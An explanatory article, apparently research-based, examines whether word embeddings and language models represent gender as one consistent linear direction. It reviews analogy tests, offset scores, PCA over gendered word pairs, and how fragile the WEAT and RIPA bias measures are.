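# Whether language models represent gender as one consistent direction across different concepts

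## What is a gender direction, and what would make it consistent?

A gender direction is a vector, or list of numbers, that researchers use to stand for the difference between male and female in the way a language model represents words. Language models turn each word into a vector, and subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman" gives a result similar to the vector for "queen" minus the vector for "king". If the same difference separated every male word from its female counterpart, gender would have one fixed direction in the model, and anyone could measure or change it with elementary algebra. Researchers have to test how closely models fit this description, and the answer depends on what counts as "the same" difference.

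### Words as vectors

An embedding is the vector that a model assigns to a word. The principle behind it dates from the 1950s, when linguists noticed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar contexts. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes how the program word2vec uses this principle to compute embeddings. The program gives every word a random vector and then goes through a large body of text. Each time "apricot" occurs, for example, the program moves its vector a little closer to those of nearby words, such as "jam", and further from those of words drawn at random, such as "Tolstoy". The finished vectors usually contain between 50 and 1,000 numbers, none of which has a clear meaning on its own. These embeddings are called static because each word has the same vector in every sentence.

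A large language model also starts from a table with one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), but it then passes that vector through a stack of layers, and each layer changes it in the light of the surrounding text. The vector at a given layer is a hidden state. "Nurse" has one hidden state in "She is a nurse" and another in "He is a nurse". To predict the next token, the model compares the last hidden state with an unembedding vector, of which it holds one for every token in its vocabulary. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write this as

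P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final hidden state for the text x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the candidate token y. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results. A gender direction could therefore exist among static embeddings, among the hidden states of some layer, or among unembedding vectors, and finding it in one of these places does not establish it in the others.

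Subtraction also works number by number. Suppose that a model used only two numbers per word and placed "man" at (2, 1), "woman" at (2, 3), "king" at (6, 1.5) and "queen" at (5.5, 3.1). Then "woman" minus "man" is (0, 2), and "queen" minus "king" is (-0.5, 1.6). These pair differences are not equal, but they point almost the same way. The usual measure of that is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths:

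cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here the dot product is 3.2 and the lengths are 2 and about 1.68, so the cosine is about 0.95. A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, 0 that they are perpendicular, and -1 that they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have many more dimensions than this example, which makes random directions more likely to be nearly perpendicular. In 300 dimensions, about 90% of random pairs of directions have a cosine between -0.1 and 0.1. A cosine of 0.4 between two real pair differences is therefore well above chance but far below 1.

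### The claim of 2013

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) introduced the modern form of this claim in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They took word vectors from a recurrent neural network (an early type of language model) trained on 320 million words of broadcast news, and proposed that all pairs of words with a given relation differ by the same vector offset. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they computed king - man + woman and chose the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to the result. In the example above, the result is (6, 3.5), which is close to "queen" at (5.5, 3.1).

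Their main test had 8,000 questions about inflection, such as "year" and "years" or "see" and "saw". Their best vectors got just under 40% of them right, while guessing would get far less than 1%. Their evidence on gender was only the king and queen example and a diagram with three word pairs. In the same year, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced the word2vec models and a larger test, which included a man-woman category with pairs such as "brother" and "sister". The search for an answer in that test excludes the words in the question, which makes the test easier to pass than it sounds.

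The example became more influential than its evidence justified. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) think it probably helped make linear representation a prominent idea. Their paper, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, covers the hypothesis that neural networks represent concepts as directions. They counted 447 new papers that used the term in 2025 alone.

### Three senses of "consistent"

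Park and colleagues separated three things that people mean when they call a concept linear. Applied to gender across different concepts, they give three senses of consistency:

- Parallelism: pair differences from different concepts point the same way, as when "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".
- Measurement transfer: a direction learned from some words correctly sorts words of another kind, as when a classifier trained on family words also separates kings from queens.
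- Intervention transfer: adding or removing the direction has the same effect across concepts and contexts, as when one added vector turns "he" into "she" in any sentence.

A model can have one of these properties and lack another. For example, the differences between gendered word pairs can be parallel even when a classifier trained on one pair fails on another. Suppose "monk" is at (3, 4) and "nun" is at (3, 6) in the two-number model. Their difference is (0, 2), the same as that of "man" and "woman". But a classifier trained on "man" and "woman" would draw its line halfway between them, at height 2, and would label both "monk" and "nun" female. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found something similar in a word2vec embedding of Google News articles, where "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of the paper's gender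 direction, with "female" further out. They guessed that phrases such as "male nurse" might be the reason.

A direction can predict gender across different concepts even if adding it to the hidden states doesn't change the model's output for all of them. For example, a classifier trained on the hidden states of sentences about kings and queens might also identify the gender of a nurse correctly. Adding its direction might still change the next pronoun only in the royal sentences, if the later layers take the nurse's gender from another part of the hidden state. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a feature is readable from the claim that the model uses it. A classifier may also detect features that are only correlated with gender. Park and colleagues point out that if French text were disproportionately about men, a gender classifier could partly become a detector of French.

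A steering vector (one that a researcher adds to hidden states to change a model's output) can also make the female word more likely in several word pairs whose gender differences aren't parallel. The log-odds of "actress" over "actor" as the next token equal the dot product of the hidden state with the difference between the two words' unembedding vectors. Suppose that difference is (3, 1), and the difference for "waitress" and "waiter" is (-3, 1). The cosine between them is -0.8, so they point in nearly opposite directions. But adding (0, 1) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of the female word by exactly 1 in both pairs, because (0, 1) has a dot product of 1 with each difference.

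Park and colleagues proved that the senses are connected in an ideal case. If all the differences between paired unembedding vectors for a concept are positive multiples of one vector, then that vector can be used to predict from any hidden state which member of a pair the model will favour. The proof requires the differences to be exactly parallel, which they are not in real models, and Lee and colleagues stress that it covers only the last layer. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that an offset between words and the weights of a classifier are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. If a matrix A changes the coordinates of the space, an offset v becomes Av, but the classifier's weights must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of A to give the same outputs. Evidence for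 a consistent offset therefore need not support a claim about the classifier's weights, or the reverse.

By the same argument, a cosine between pair differences is meaningful only relative to a stated way of measuring angles. If we treat the four toy words as unembedding vectors, multiply their first number by ten, and divide the first number of every hidden state by ten, all the dot products stay the same, so the model makes exactly the same predictions. But the pair differences become (0, 2) and (-5, 1.6), and their cosine drops from 0.95 to 0.30. Training does not determine which of the two sets of vectors is right. The fair comparison is with the cosines for other word pairs, or random ones, measured in the same way.

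### Definitional, stereotypical and grammatical gender

A word's gender can be definitional, stereotypical or grammatical. Definitional gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "queen" and "brother". Stereotypical gender comes from association, as with "nurse", which many people associate with women although anyone can be a nurse. When Bolukbasi and colleagues asked American crowd workers for examples of these two kinds, they gave words such as "waitress" and "menswear" for the first and "sewing" and "football" for the second. Grammatical gender is a system of noun classes. Every Spanish noun belongs to one, so "mesa" (table) is feminine even though a table isn't female. Because articles and adjectives agree with the noun, "mesa" and "reina" (queen) often appear near the same feminine words in text. A direction computed from the Spanish words for king and queen may therefore also separate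 nouns for objects by their grammatical gender.

Studies of "gender" in language models may therefore be about different things. Lee and colleagues give the example of two well-known results, one about turning "king" into "queen" and the other about gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". A direction could work for the first and fail for the second without contradiction.

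English makes the comparison harder because only some of its words come in gendered pairs. Family words do because they mark sex, which is the only difference between an aunt and an uncle. Royal titles do too, and they developed in societies where inheritance and marriage treated men and women differently. Most occupation words, such as "engineer", "librarian" and "nurse", name only the work and have no separate male and female forms, so there is no pair to subtract. Where a pair does exist, as with "actor" and "actress", the male form often also serves as the general one.

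Words that are not natural gender counterparts can still be paired. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that in their embedding, "man" minus "woman" roughly equalled "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". But a programmer and a homemaker also differ in pay, place of work and much else, so this pair does not isolate gender, as "king" and "queen" nearly do.

Occupation words without male and female partners can't be tested by comparing two differences. Instead, researchers take a direction from words that do have partners, compute how far each occupation lies along it, and compare the scores with something outside the model, such as people's judgements of which jobs are stereotypically female or the share of workers in each job who are women. This tests measurement transfer but cannot show parallelism. A single score proves little, because almost any vector has some component along any given direction,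 so the evidence comes from how the scores order many occupations.

### What depends on it

Much of the work on gender bias assumes that one direction is enough. Bolukbasi and colleagues allowed for a gender subspace of several dimensions but used only one, which they built from ten pairs of gendered words. They measured bias as the average absolute cosine between that direction and words that should be neutral, and reduced it by subtracting each neutral word's component along the direction. Both procedures assume that a direction learned mostly from words like "she" and "daughter" also carries the stereotypes attached to "nurse" and "engineer". If part of the stereotype lies elsewhere in the space, the measurement is too low and the subtraction leaves that part in place.

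They were concerned about practical harm. Suppose a search engine uses embeddings to rank computer science students' web pages, and two pages differ only in the names John and Mary. John's page would rank higher because the embedding places "John" closer to "computer programmer". An engineer who had removed a gender direction that did not cover names would believe the problem was solved, but John's page would still rank higher.

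### Two values

Nearly all this research treats gender as having two values, because a pair difference has two ends. Park and colleagues restrict themselves to two-valued concepts to keep the exposition simple. Other research on language processing also tends to treat gender this way. *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) analysed 150 language-processing papers that mention gender and found that only 5.6% explicitly modelled it as including non-binary identities and only 5.5% distinguished social from linguistic gender. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this two-valued treatment of gender among the field's main limitations, along with its concentration on English. More recently, *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) found that most of the literature still compares cisgender women with cisgender men and puts other people in a separate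 category.

On a single line from male to female, "table", "parent" and "non-binary" could all get the same score near the middle, even though "table" has nothing to do with gender, "parent" leaves it open, and "non-binary" names one. Telling them apart takes at least one more dimension, which adding more man-woman pairs won't provide. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) notes that English speakers now use singular "they", and Swedish speakers "hen", both for non-binary people and for someone of unknown gender. Even the pronoun therefore doesn't settle which meaning a model ought to represent.

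Results based on two genders can't simply be extended to non-binary genders. According to *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (2021), biases against non-binary people can differ in kind from those between men and women, and non-binary terms are so rare in text that models learn unstable representations of them. A low cosine similarity between two non-binary terms might therefore reflect scarce data as easily as a real difference in how the model treats them.

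## Does the king and queen analogy show a shared direction?

The analogy is weak evidence for a shared direction. A program can answer "queen" even when "queen" minus "king" is perpendicular to "woman" minus "man", because the usual test excludes the answer that the arithmetic most often gives. Better measurements show that the differences between paired words in static embeddings share some of their direction, but most are closer to perpendicular than parallel to each other.

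### How the test works

To answer "man is to woman as king is to what?", a program computes king - man + woman and ranks every word in the vocabulary by its cosine with the result. It then removes the three input words and returns the highest-ranked remaining word. Removing the input words makes a high score on such questions weaker evidence that woman - man and queen - king are the same. Suppose that "man" is at (0, 0), "woman" at (1, 0), "king" at (10, 0) and "queen" at (10, 1). Then woman - man is (1, 0) and queen - king is (0, 1), which are perpendicular. The arithmetic gives (11, 0), and the nearest word is "king", at a distance of 1, followed by "queen" at about 1.41 and "woman" at 10. A program that ranked by distance would return "queen" only because it had removed "king". Ranking by cosine also gives "queen" only after the input words are removed, since "king" and "woman" both score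 1 and "queen" scores 0.995.

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, split the score into parts that show why this happens. Write b for "king", b* for "queen", o₁ for "woman" minus "man" and o₂ for "queen" minus "king". Leaving aside the division by the vectors' lengths, the score of "queen" is

(b + o₁) · b* = b · b* + o₁ · o₂ + o₁ · b

In the example, this is 110 = 100 + 0 + 10. The first term reflects how similar "queen" is to "king", and the last is the same for every candidate. Only the middle term depends on whether the two differences point the same way, and here it is zero. When Fournier and colleagues computed the three terms for 40 relations in the word2vec embedding of Google News, the first was large and the middle one was almost always smaller, though always positive on average.

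### When "king" is a permitted answer

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tested how much of the usual score depends on the difference vector. He used word2vec embeddings and the larger test from 2013, which covers 14 kinds of relation and includes 506 gender questions. When he allowed the input words as answers, the program returned the start word ("king" in the example above) for 93% of the questions and the word in the position of "woman" for another 5%.

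He also tried simpler rules, including one that ignores "man" and "woman" and returns the nearest neighbour of "king". With the input words excluded, the standard method got 60% of the questions right in one embedding and this rule got 24%, so the difference vector does help. But how much it helped varied greatly between relations. For plurals, the nearest neighbour alone was right 70% of the time, and subtracting the plural difference instead of adding it still gave the right plural in 45% of cases. Success on plurals may therefore show only that a word and its plural, such as "banana" and "bananas", lie close together.

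Another check is to reverse the questions. The direction from woman to man is the opposite of the direction from man to woman, so accuracy would stay the same if the test measured only direction. Linzen found that accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average, and from 90% to 53% for well-known capitals. It tended to fall most for relations where the nearest-neighbour rule also did worse in reverse.

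Later experiments confirmed the effect of excluding the input words. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, ran the 2013 test on the Google News embedding, and accuracy fell from 71% to 21% when they allowed the input words as answers. Most of the changed answers took the form "man is to king as woman is to king". Accuracy fell from 73% to 45% for a variant that multiplies and divides cosines instead of adding and subtracting them.

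Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017), in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*, found the same pattern on a larger set of questions and concluded that the difference is usually too short to move the start word to a new neighbour. Fournier and colleagues disagree about the cause. In the embedding they studied, pair differences are about as long as the word vectors, so adding one to the start word gives a point far from it. But few words lie in that direction, so the start word is still the nearest.

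How well must two differences line up for "queen" to beat "king" without the exclusion? If all word vectors have length 1, the condition is

o₁ · o₂ > 1 - cos(b, b*)

The right-hand side equals half the squared length of o₂. So if the two differences are equally long, the cosine between them must be above 0.5 to pass the unrestricted test. Differences with a cosine of 0.3 would fail, although they would be far better aligned than random vectors in 300 dimensions. Failing this test therefore doesn't rule out a shared direction, and the usual test is too lenient to establish one.

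Rogers and colleagues also showed that the answer depends on which pair supplies the difference. They took ten pairs such as "tell" and "retell", and used each to find the partner of "marry". Only "apply" and "reapply" led to "remarry". The others led to words such as "marries", "marrying" and "betrothed". The distance from "marry" to "remarry" was the same each time, so the ten differences must have varied. Gendered pairs have similar irregularities. For example, "queen" is also the name of a rock band, so its vector reflects contexts unrelated to monarchy or women.

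### A harder set of questions

The average score also depends on which relations a test includes. *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka, 2016) introduced the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. Gladkova and colleagues trained a model using GloVe, a method similar to word2vec, and it scored 80.4% on the 2013 test but only 28.5% on BATS.

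Much of the difference comes from the mix of questions. Capitals are among the easier relations, and they make up 57% of the semantic questions in the 2013 test. BATS gives equal weight to harder relations, such as synonyms and words formed with prefixes and suffixes. The fall from 75% to under 30% is therefore not specific to gender. Still, gender was not one of the easy relations. In embeddings that Gladkova and colleagues built by compressing a table of word counts, accuracy on pairs such as "actor" and "actress" was 20% to 25%, depending on how much surrounding text they counted as context. For countries and capitals, it was 69% to 79%.

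A low score does not show that the embedding lacks the information. In *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) replaced the single example pair with the average difference of many pairs. On a group of ten BATS relations, one of which is gender, this raised GloVe's accuracy from 31.5% to 44.8% and word2vec's from 26.5% to 34.6%. Averaging should help if each difference consists of a shared part and a part specific to the pair, because the specific parts tend to cancel out.

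They also tried a method that trains a classifier to recognise the target class, such as words for women, and then looks for a word that belongs to this class and is close to "king". This method doesn't use differences between words, and it raised Word2vec's accuracy on the same ten relations to 43.6%. It can succeed if some direction separates female words from other words, even if the differences within individual pairs aren't parallel, so it needs measurement transfer but not parallelism.

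The opposite experiment scores candidates by direction alone, choosing the word whose difference from "king" has the highest cosine with "woman" minus "man". This seems to test the claim more directly. In the comparison by Drozd and colleagues, GloVe's accuracy on the 2013 test fell from 79.6% with the usual method to 33.5% with this one, so much of the usual method's success depends on the answer's similarity to the start word.

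### Measuring the differences directly

Fournier and colleagues argued that these failures leave the main question open, because pair differences could share a direction even if the analogy test is a bad way to detect it. They proposed two scores that compare the differences with one another, without searching for a nearest word.

The offset concentration score is the average cosine between the differences within a relation. For N word pairs, with each difference oᵢ scaled to length 1, it is

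OCS = (1 / (N(N - 1))) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

A score of 1 means that all the differences are parallel. But a positive score alone does not show that the embedding links each word to its own partner. If male words lay in one region of the space and female words in another, the differences from "king" to "actress" and from "actor" to "queen" would also point in roughly the same direction, from the male region to the female one.

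The pairing consistency score controls for this. The researchers kept the first word of every pair and shuffled the second words, so that "king" might get "actress" and "actor" might get "queen". They computed the probability that a cosine between two true differences exceeds a cosine between two shuffled ones, and averaged the result over 50 shuffles. A score of 0.5 means correct pairing has no effect, and 1 means the true differences always align better than the shuffled ones.

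The scores for word2vec, averaged over the ten relations in each BATS group, were as follows:

| Group of relations | Example | Concentration, true pairs | Concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | student, students | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Word formation | create, recreate | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| World knowledge, including gender | actor, actress | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
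| Dictionary relations | sofa, couch | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

In the group that includes gender, most of the concentration remains after shuffling. Fournier and colleagues got a higher concentration, 0.260, when they paired words from different relations within this group, such as countries with animal sounds. An average cosine of 0.2 may therefore reflect little more than two separate clusters of words. These figures are averages for the whole group, which also contains capitals, animal sounds and the colours of things, so gender could be well above or below the average.

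Pairing consistency for the same group also varied by embedding. It was 0.623 in GloVe, 0.674 in Numberbatch, which draws on a database of general knowledge as well as text, and only 0.513 in the static token embeddings of GPT-2, an early large language model. Numberbatch had the highest consistency of the six embeddings but answered only 5.6% of this group's questions correctly on the usual analogy test, compared with 19.8% for word2vec, so the test can rank embeddings in the wrong order. These results don't cover hidden states or unembedding vectors, and Park and colleagues looked for shared differences in a later model, Llama-2.

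Low pairing consistency would also be weaker evidence against a gender direction than against a "capital of" direction, which is of little use unless it leads from France to Paris rather than to Beijing. A gender direction could still separate male from female words if it led from "king" towards female words in general, and the shuffled difference from "king" to "actress" would contain that direction too. The pairing score tests the stricter claim behind the king and queen analogy, that the difference leads to "queen" in particular.

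In *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, Fournier and Dunbar (2021) later summarized the parallelism in word embeddings as weak. They described the differences between word vectors as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, but more parallel than those for mismatched pairs. In *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) compared differences between word vectors with people's ratings of how similar two relations are, and found that the match varied widely between relations.

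### Analogies that a program generates

The standard test starts from three words that a researcher has chosen. Bolukbasi and colleagues supplied only "she" and "he", and had a program search for pairs of words with a similar difference. They scored each pair x and y by

S(x, y) = cos(she - he, x - y) if |x - y| ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise.

They scaled all word vectors to length 1 and set the threshold δ to 1, so the angle between x and y can be at most 60 degrees. Without a threshold, the best partner for most words was "her", because "her" is much more feminine than a random word. The threshold restricts the search to words with related meanings.

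The program searched 26,377 common words and phrases, and ten American crowd workers judged each of the top 150 pairs. At least five workers considered 72 of the pairs appropriate as gender analogies, and the paper reports that at least five considered 29 pairs stereotyped. However, the full list of ratings shows 38 pairs with at least five stereotype votes and 29 with at least six. All ten workers accepted "queen" and "king" as appropriate. All ten called "midwife" and "doctor" a stereotype, and nine said the same of "sewing" and "carpentry". Most workers considered some pairs, such as "wonderful" and "great", neither appropriate nor stereotyped.

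This is better evidence for a shared direction than a single analogy, because the score depends on the angle between the differences. Definitional pairs and stereotypical pairs both appear among those best aligned with "she" minus "he". But the program picked these 150 from more than 300 million possible pairs because they were so well aligned. They show that some pairs follow the direction, but not how closely a typical gendered pair follows it.

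The results also depend on the settings. Nissim and colleagues used the same rule to complete "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" With the threshold at 1, the answer was "nurse" when they searched the 10,000 most frequent words, "midwife" with 50,000 and "gynecologist" with 100,000. Lowering the threshold to 0.8 with 50,000 words changed the answer from "midwife" to "doctors". The rule always gives "doctor" a score of 0, so "doctor" can be the answer only if no other word scores higher. The rule returned "doctor" when they allowed the input words as answers and lowered the threshold to 0.5.

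### The computer programmer and the homemaker

The best-known result about gender in word embeddings is the analogy between "computer programmer" and "homemaker" in the title of the paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues. Nissim and colleagues traced it to the ordinary analogy test, which excludes the input words as possible answers. The analogy did not come from Bolukbasi and colleagues' own scoring rule, and it is not among the 150 pairs that crowd workers rated. The search for those pairs started from the 50,000 most frequent entries in the embedding, which excluded "computer programmer" because it ranks 57,255th.

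When Nissim and colleagues allowed the input words as answers, the program completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to what?" with "computer programmer", and the same analogy for "doctor" with "doctor". They argue that it is unfair to call an embedding biased for not giving an answer that the program forbids. Excluding the input words still allows the expected answer to the "king" analogy, but for a gender-neutral occupation it removes the answer that an unbiased embedding should give.

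Bolukbasi and colleagues knew about the exclusion. They explain in an appendix that the closest word is often the start word itself, and they give this as a reason for designing a different rule. The analogy in their title spread without that explanation. It shows only that "homemaker" was the closest word the program could return, not that the two differences are nearly equal.

Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper on racial bias whose first version reported the analogy "black is to criminal as Caucasian is to police". The 2019 team had accidentally asked the reverse question, and their actual result was "Caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They still found examples that seemed to confirm the expected bias because they looked through a list of top answers instead of taking the first. They corrected the mistake in later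 versions.

Excluding the input words from the possible answers cannot explain every stereotyped result, and Nissim and colleagues do not conclude that embeddings are free of bias. In the original Google News embedding, "he is to doctor as she is to what?" gave "nurse". After Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the gender direction from gender-neutral words, the same question gave "physician". "Doctor" was excluded both times, so the different answer must come from the change in the vectors. This is evidence that gender influenced the first answer, but it does not show that "nurse" minus "doctor" is parallel to "she" minus "he".

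## How parallel are gendered word pairs, and does the choice of pairs matter?

In the best-studied static embedding, the difference vectors of common gendered word pairs are about 60 degrees apart on average. They are much better aligned than random difference vectors, and almost any of these pairs can sort strongly gendered words by gender. But two pairs often sort weakly gendered words differently, including many occupations, so the choice of pairs matters a great deal for those words. Averaging many pairs makes the resulting direction more stable but doesn't make the pairs more parallel.

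### Building a direction from ten pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues built their gender direction from ten pairs: she and he, her and his, woman and man, Mary and John, herself and himself, daughter and son, mother and father, gal and guy, girl and boy, and female and male. They used several pairs because individual words can have uses unrelated to gender. "Man", for example, can be an exclamation, a word for people in general, or a verb, as in "man the station".

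They tested each pair on 100 definitional and 100 stereotypical words from their crowd workers' lists. A pair classified a word correctly if the word lay closer to the member of the pair with the same gender. Accuracy ranged from 75% to 93% for definitional words and from 75% to 91% for stereotypical words.

Bolukbasi and colleagues say that the differences between the words in gendered pairs "are not parallel in practice". They give three reasons: each pair has its own biases, some words have extra meanings (a new law can "grandfather" an old arrangement), and word counts in any finite body of text are partly random. The differences would be parallel if gender were a fixed ingredient of meaning, a view they call a caricature. "Grandmother" would then equal "wise" plus "gal", "grandfather" would equal "wise" plus "guy", and the difference between "grandmother" and "grandfather" would be the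 same as that between "gal" and "guy".

To combine the pairs, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They scaled each of the ten differences to length 1. The first component explained more than half of the variance, and they took it as the gender direction. For comparison, they ran the same analysis on ten random 300-dimensional vectors and averaged over 1,000 draws. For the random vectors, the share of variance explained declined gradually from one component to the next, with no dominant component.

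### From variance to angles

The comparison with random vectors rules out chance, but it doesn't show that the ten differences are close to parallel. Suppose that n differences all have length 1 and that any two of them have cosine c. The dot product of each difference with the average of all n is (1 + (n - 1)c) / n, because each has a dot product of 1 with itself and c with the others. The squared length of the average is the same number. The share of each difference's squared length that lies along the average direction is therefore

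share = (1 + (n - 1)c) / n

When c is positive, the average direction is also the first principal component, so this is the share of variance that the component explains.

With ten pairs, the first component explains 10% of the total at a cosine of 0, 32.5% at 0.25, and 55% at 0.5. It explains a majority once the cosine c exceeds 0.44, an angle of 64 degrees. At a cosine of 0.5, the differences are 60 degrees from one another and 42 degrees from the component meant to represent them all.

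The first component's share of the variance also depends on the number of pairs. With a cosine of 0.25 between differences, it falls from 32.5% for ten pairs to about 26% for 100, even though the pairs are equally parallel. The share can also be high when some pairs do not fit the component at all. If six of ten differences were identical and the other four were perpendicular to them and to each other, the first component would explain 60% of the variance.

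*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson, 2020) reports an average cosine of 0.5 between the difference vectors for the same ten pairs in the same Google News embedding. For 100,000 random sets of four words, the average was 0.00, with a standard deviation of 0.09. The gender pairs are therefore far more aligned than they would be by chance, and an average of 0.5 fits the finding that one component explains most of the variance.

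This average is much higher than the 0.198 that Fournier and colleagues found for the mixed group of relations that includes gender. But the ten pairs are an easy case, since they are all common pronouns, first names, words for close family and general words for people. None is a royal title or an occupation, so their average cosine doesn't show how well the direction extends to "queen" and "king" or "actress" and "actor".

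### Why each pair needs its own centre

Principal component analysis normally starts by subtracting the average of all the points. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead subtracted the midpoint of each pair from its two words. In the two-number example from earlier, "man" is at (2, 1), "woman" at (2, 3), "king" at (6, 1.5) and "queen" at (5.5, 3.1). Subtracting the midpoints moves the first pair to (0, -1) and (0, 1), and the second to (0.25, -0.8) and (-0.25, 0.8). Most of the remaining variation is in the second number, which separates male from female.

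Without this step, the analysis would find the wrong direction, because the four words vary most in their first number, which separates royalty from commoners. *VERB* (2021), a paper on visualising bias-reduction methods, lists this simpler analysis of unpaired words as one of four ways to find a gender direction. The simpler analysis works only if gender is the largest difference among the chosen words.

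A different mistake is to compute the ten differences and then subtract their average, as standard software may do automatically. The average is what the pairs share, so subtracting it removes the direction the researcher is looking for. If all ten differences were identical, only zero vectors would remain. If every two differences had the same cosine c, below 1, the first component would explain one ninth of the remaining variance whatever the value of c.

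The lengths of the differences matter too. Bolukbasi and colleagues scaled every difference to length 1 for their chart of explained variance, but their published algorithm for finding the direction doesn't scale them, so a difference twice as long as another has four times the weight.

A simpler method is to average the differences between paired words. Stoltz, Taylor and Dudley (2024), in *A Tool Kit for Relation Induction in Text Analysis*, compare this with subtracting the average of the male words from the average of the female words, and with principal component analysis. They expect all three to give similar results. The first two give identical results when the lists have the same length, because the order of adding and subtracting doesn't matter. The average direction therefore doesn't depend on which female word is matched with which male word.

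The principal component depends on how the words are paired. Antoniak and Mimno (2021), in *Bad Seeds*, trained word2vec embeddings on 8,888 *New York Times* articles from the spring of 2016 and analysed the ten gender pairs. One component dominated with the original pairs, but none did when they shuffled the pairs so that "mother", for example, might be matched with "son".

The words at the ends of the shuffled component suggest why. "Son", "father", "mother" and "aunt" were all at the same end, so the component had more to do with family than with gender. A difference such as "mother" minus "son" contains generation as well as gender, and other mismatched pairs add further contrasts. Shuffling doesn't change the average of the differences, so gender is still in that average, but it no longer accounts for most of their variance.

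However, a dominant first component doesn't prove that the pairs are good. For pairs about social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", Antoniak and Mimno found that shuffling increased the first component's share of the variance. Researchers therefore have to check which words lie at each end of the component before naming it.

### WEAT, RIPA and the gender of a door

Researchers use gendered pairs mainly to score other words, and the two best-known scores treat the pairs differently. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in 2017. It takes two sets of attribute words, X and Y, such as male and female words, and gives each word w the score

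s(w, X, Y) = average cos(w, x) over X - average cos(w, y) over Y

The test then compares two sets of target words, such as words for science and words for the arts. Its effect size is the difference between the two sets' average scores, divided by the standard deviation of the scores of all the target words.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, showed how much the result can depend on the attribute words. "Door" was more male than "curtain" when the attributes were "masculine" and "feminine", but more female when they were "man" and "woman". Replacing "feminine" with "girly" in the first pair reversed the result for "bowtie" and "corsage".

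Each of these comparisons had the largest possible effect size because each target set contained only one word. The standard deviation is then half the absolute difference between the two scores, so the effect size is always 2 or -2, however weak the association. For "dog" and "cat", the effect size was 2 even though the difference was only 0.001 with the attributes "womanly" and "manly". The p-value of 0 also means little, because two words can be assigned to two sets in only two ways.

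These examples are contrived, as Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge, and the original WEAT used sets of several words, which makes such reversals less likely. Still, the sign did change. If all vectors have length 1, the comparison is a dot product between two differences. The dot product of "door" minus "curtain" with "masculine" minus "feminine" was positive, but with "man" minus "woman" it was negative. Two differences that both represent gender can therefore rank the same words in opposite orders.

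Ethayarajh and colleagues also found a problem with WEAT's use of cosines. A cosine divides by the length of each vector, and in word2vec embeddings the length is related to how often the word occurs. If "he" is more common than "she", a word with the same dot product with both can still get a gendered score. They proposed a replacement, the relational inner product association (RIPA). For a single pair x and y, it is

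RIPA(w) = w · (x - y) / |x - y|

RIPA divides the difference between a pair's word vectors by its length, but not each word's vector by its own length. For several pairs, it replaces the scaled difference with the first principal component of their differences. In a Wikipedia embedding, where negative scores mean female, the average score over the ten pairs was -0.826 for "queen" and 0.200 for "king", so zero is not halfway between the two scores.

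According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, RIPA is robust to the choice of pair, and replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" would have a negligible effect. Their argument is valid if the difference between the two words' vectors is roughly the same for both pairs. In an idealised word2vec model, this would require every word in the vocabulary to have the same ratio of its probability near "king" to its probability near "queen" as it has for "man" and "woman". Real pairs do not meet this condition. When Zhang and colleagues made the substitution on a list of 320 professions, 91 (28%) changed gender.

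### What happens when the pair changes

Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of test with each of the ten pairs, scoring the 320 professions by RIPA, the WEAT score for single words, and a neighbourhood score. The neighbourhood score counts how many of a word's 100 nearest gender-neutral neighbours lean female and how many lean male. With a single pair, the WEAT score equals Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection onto the difference between the pair's vectors, if all word vectors have length 1.

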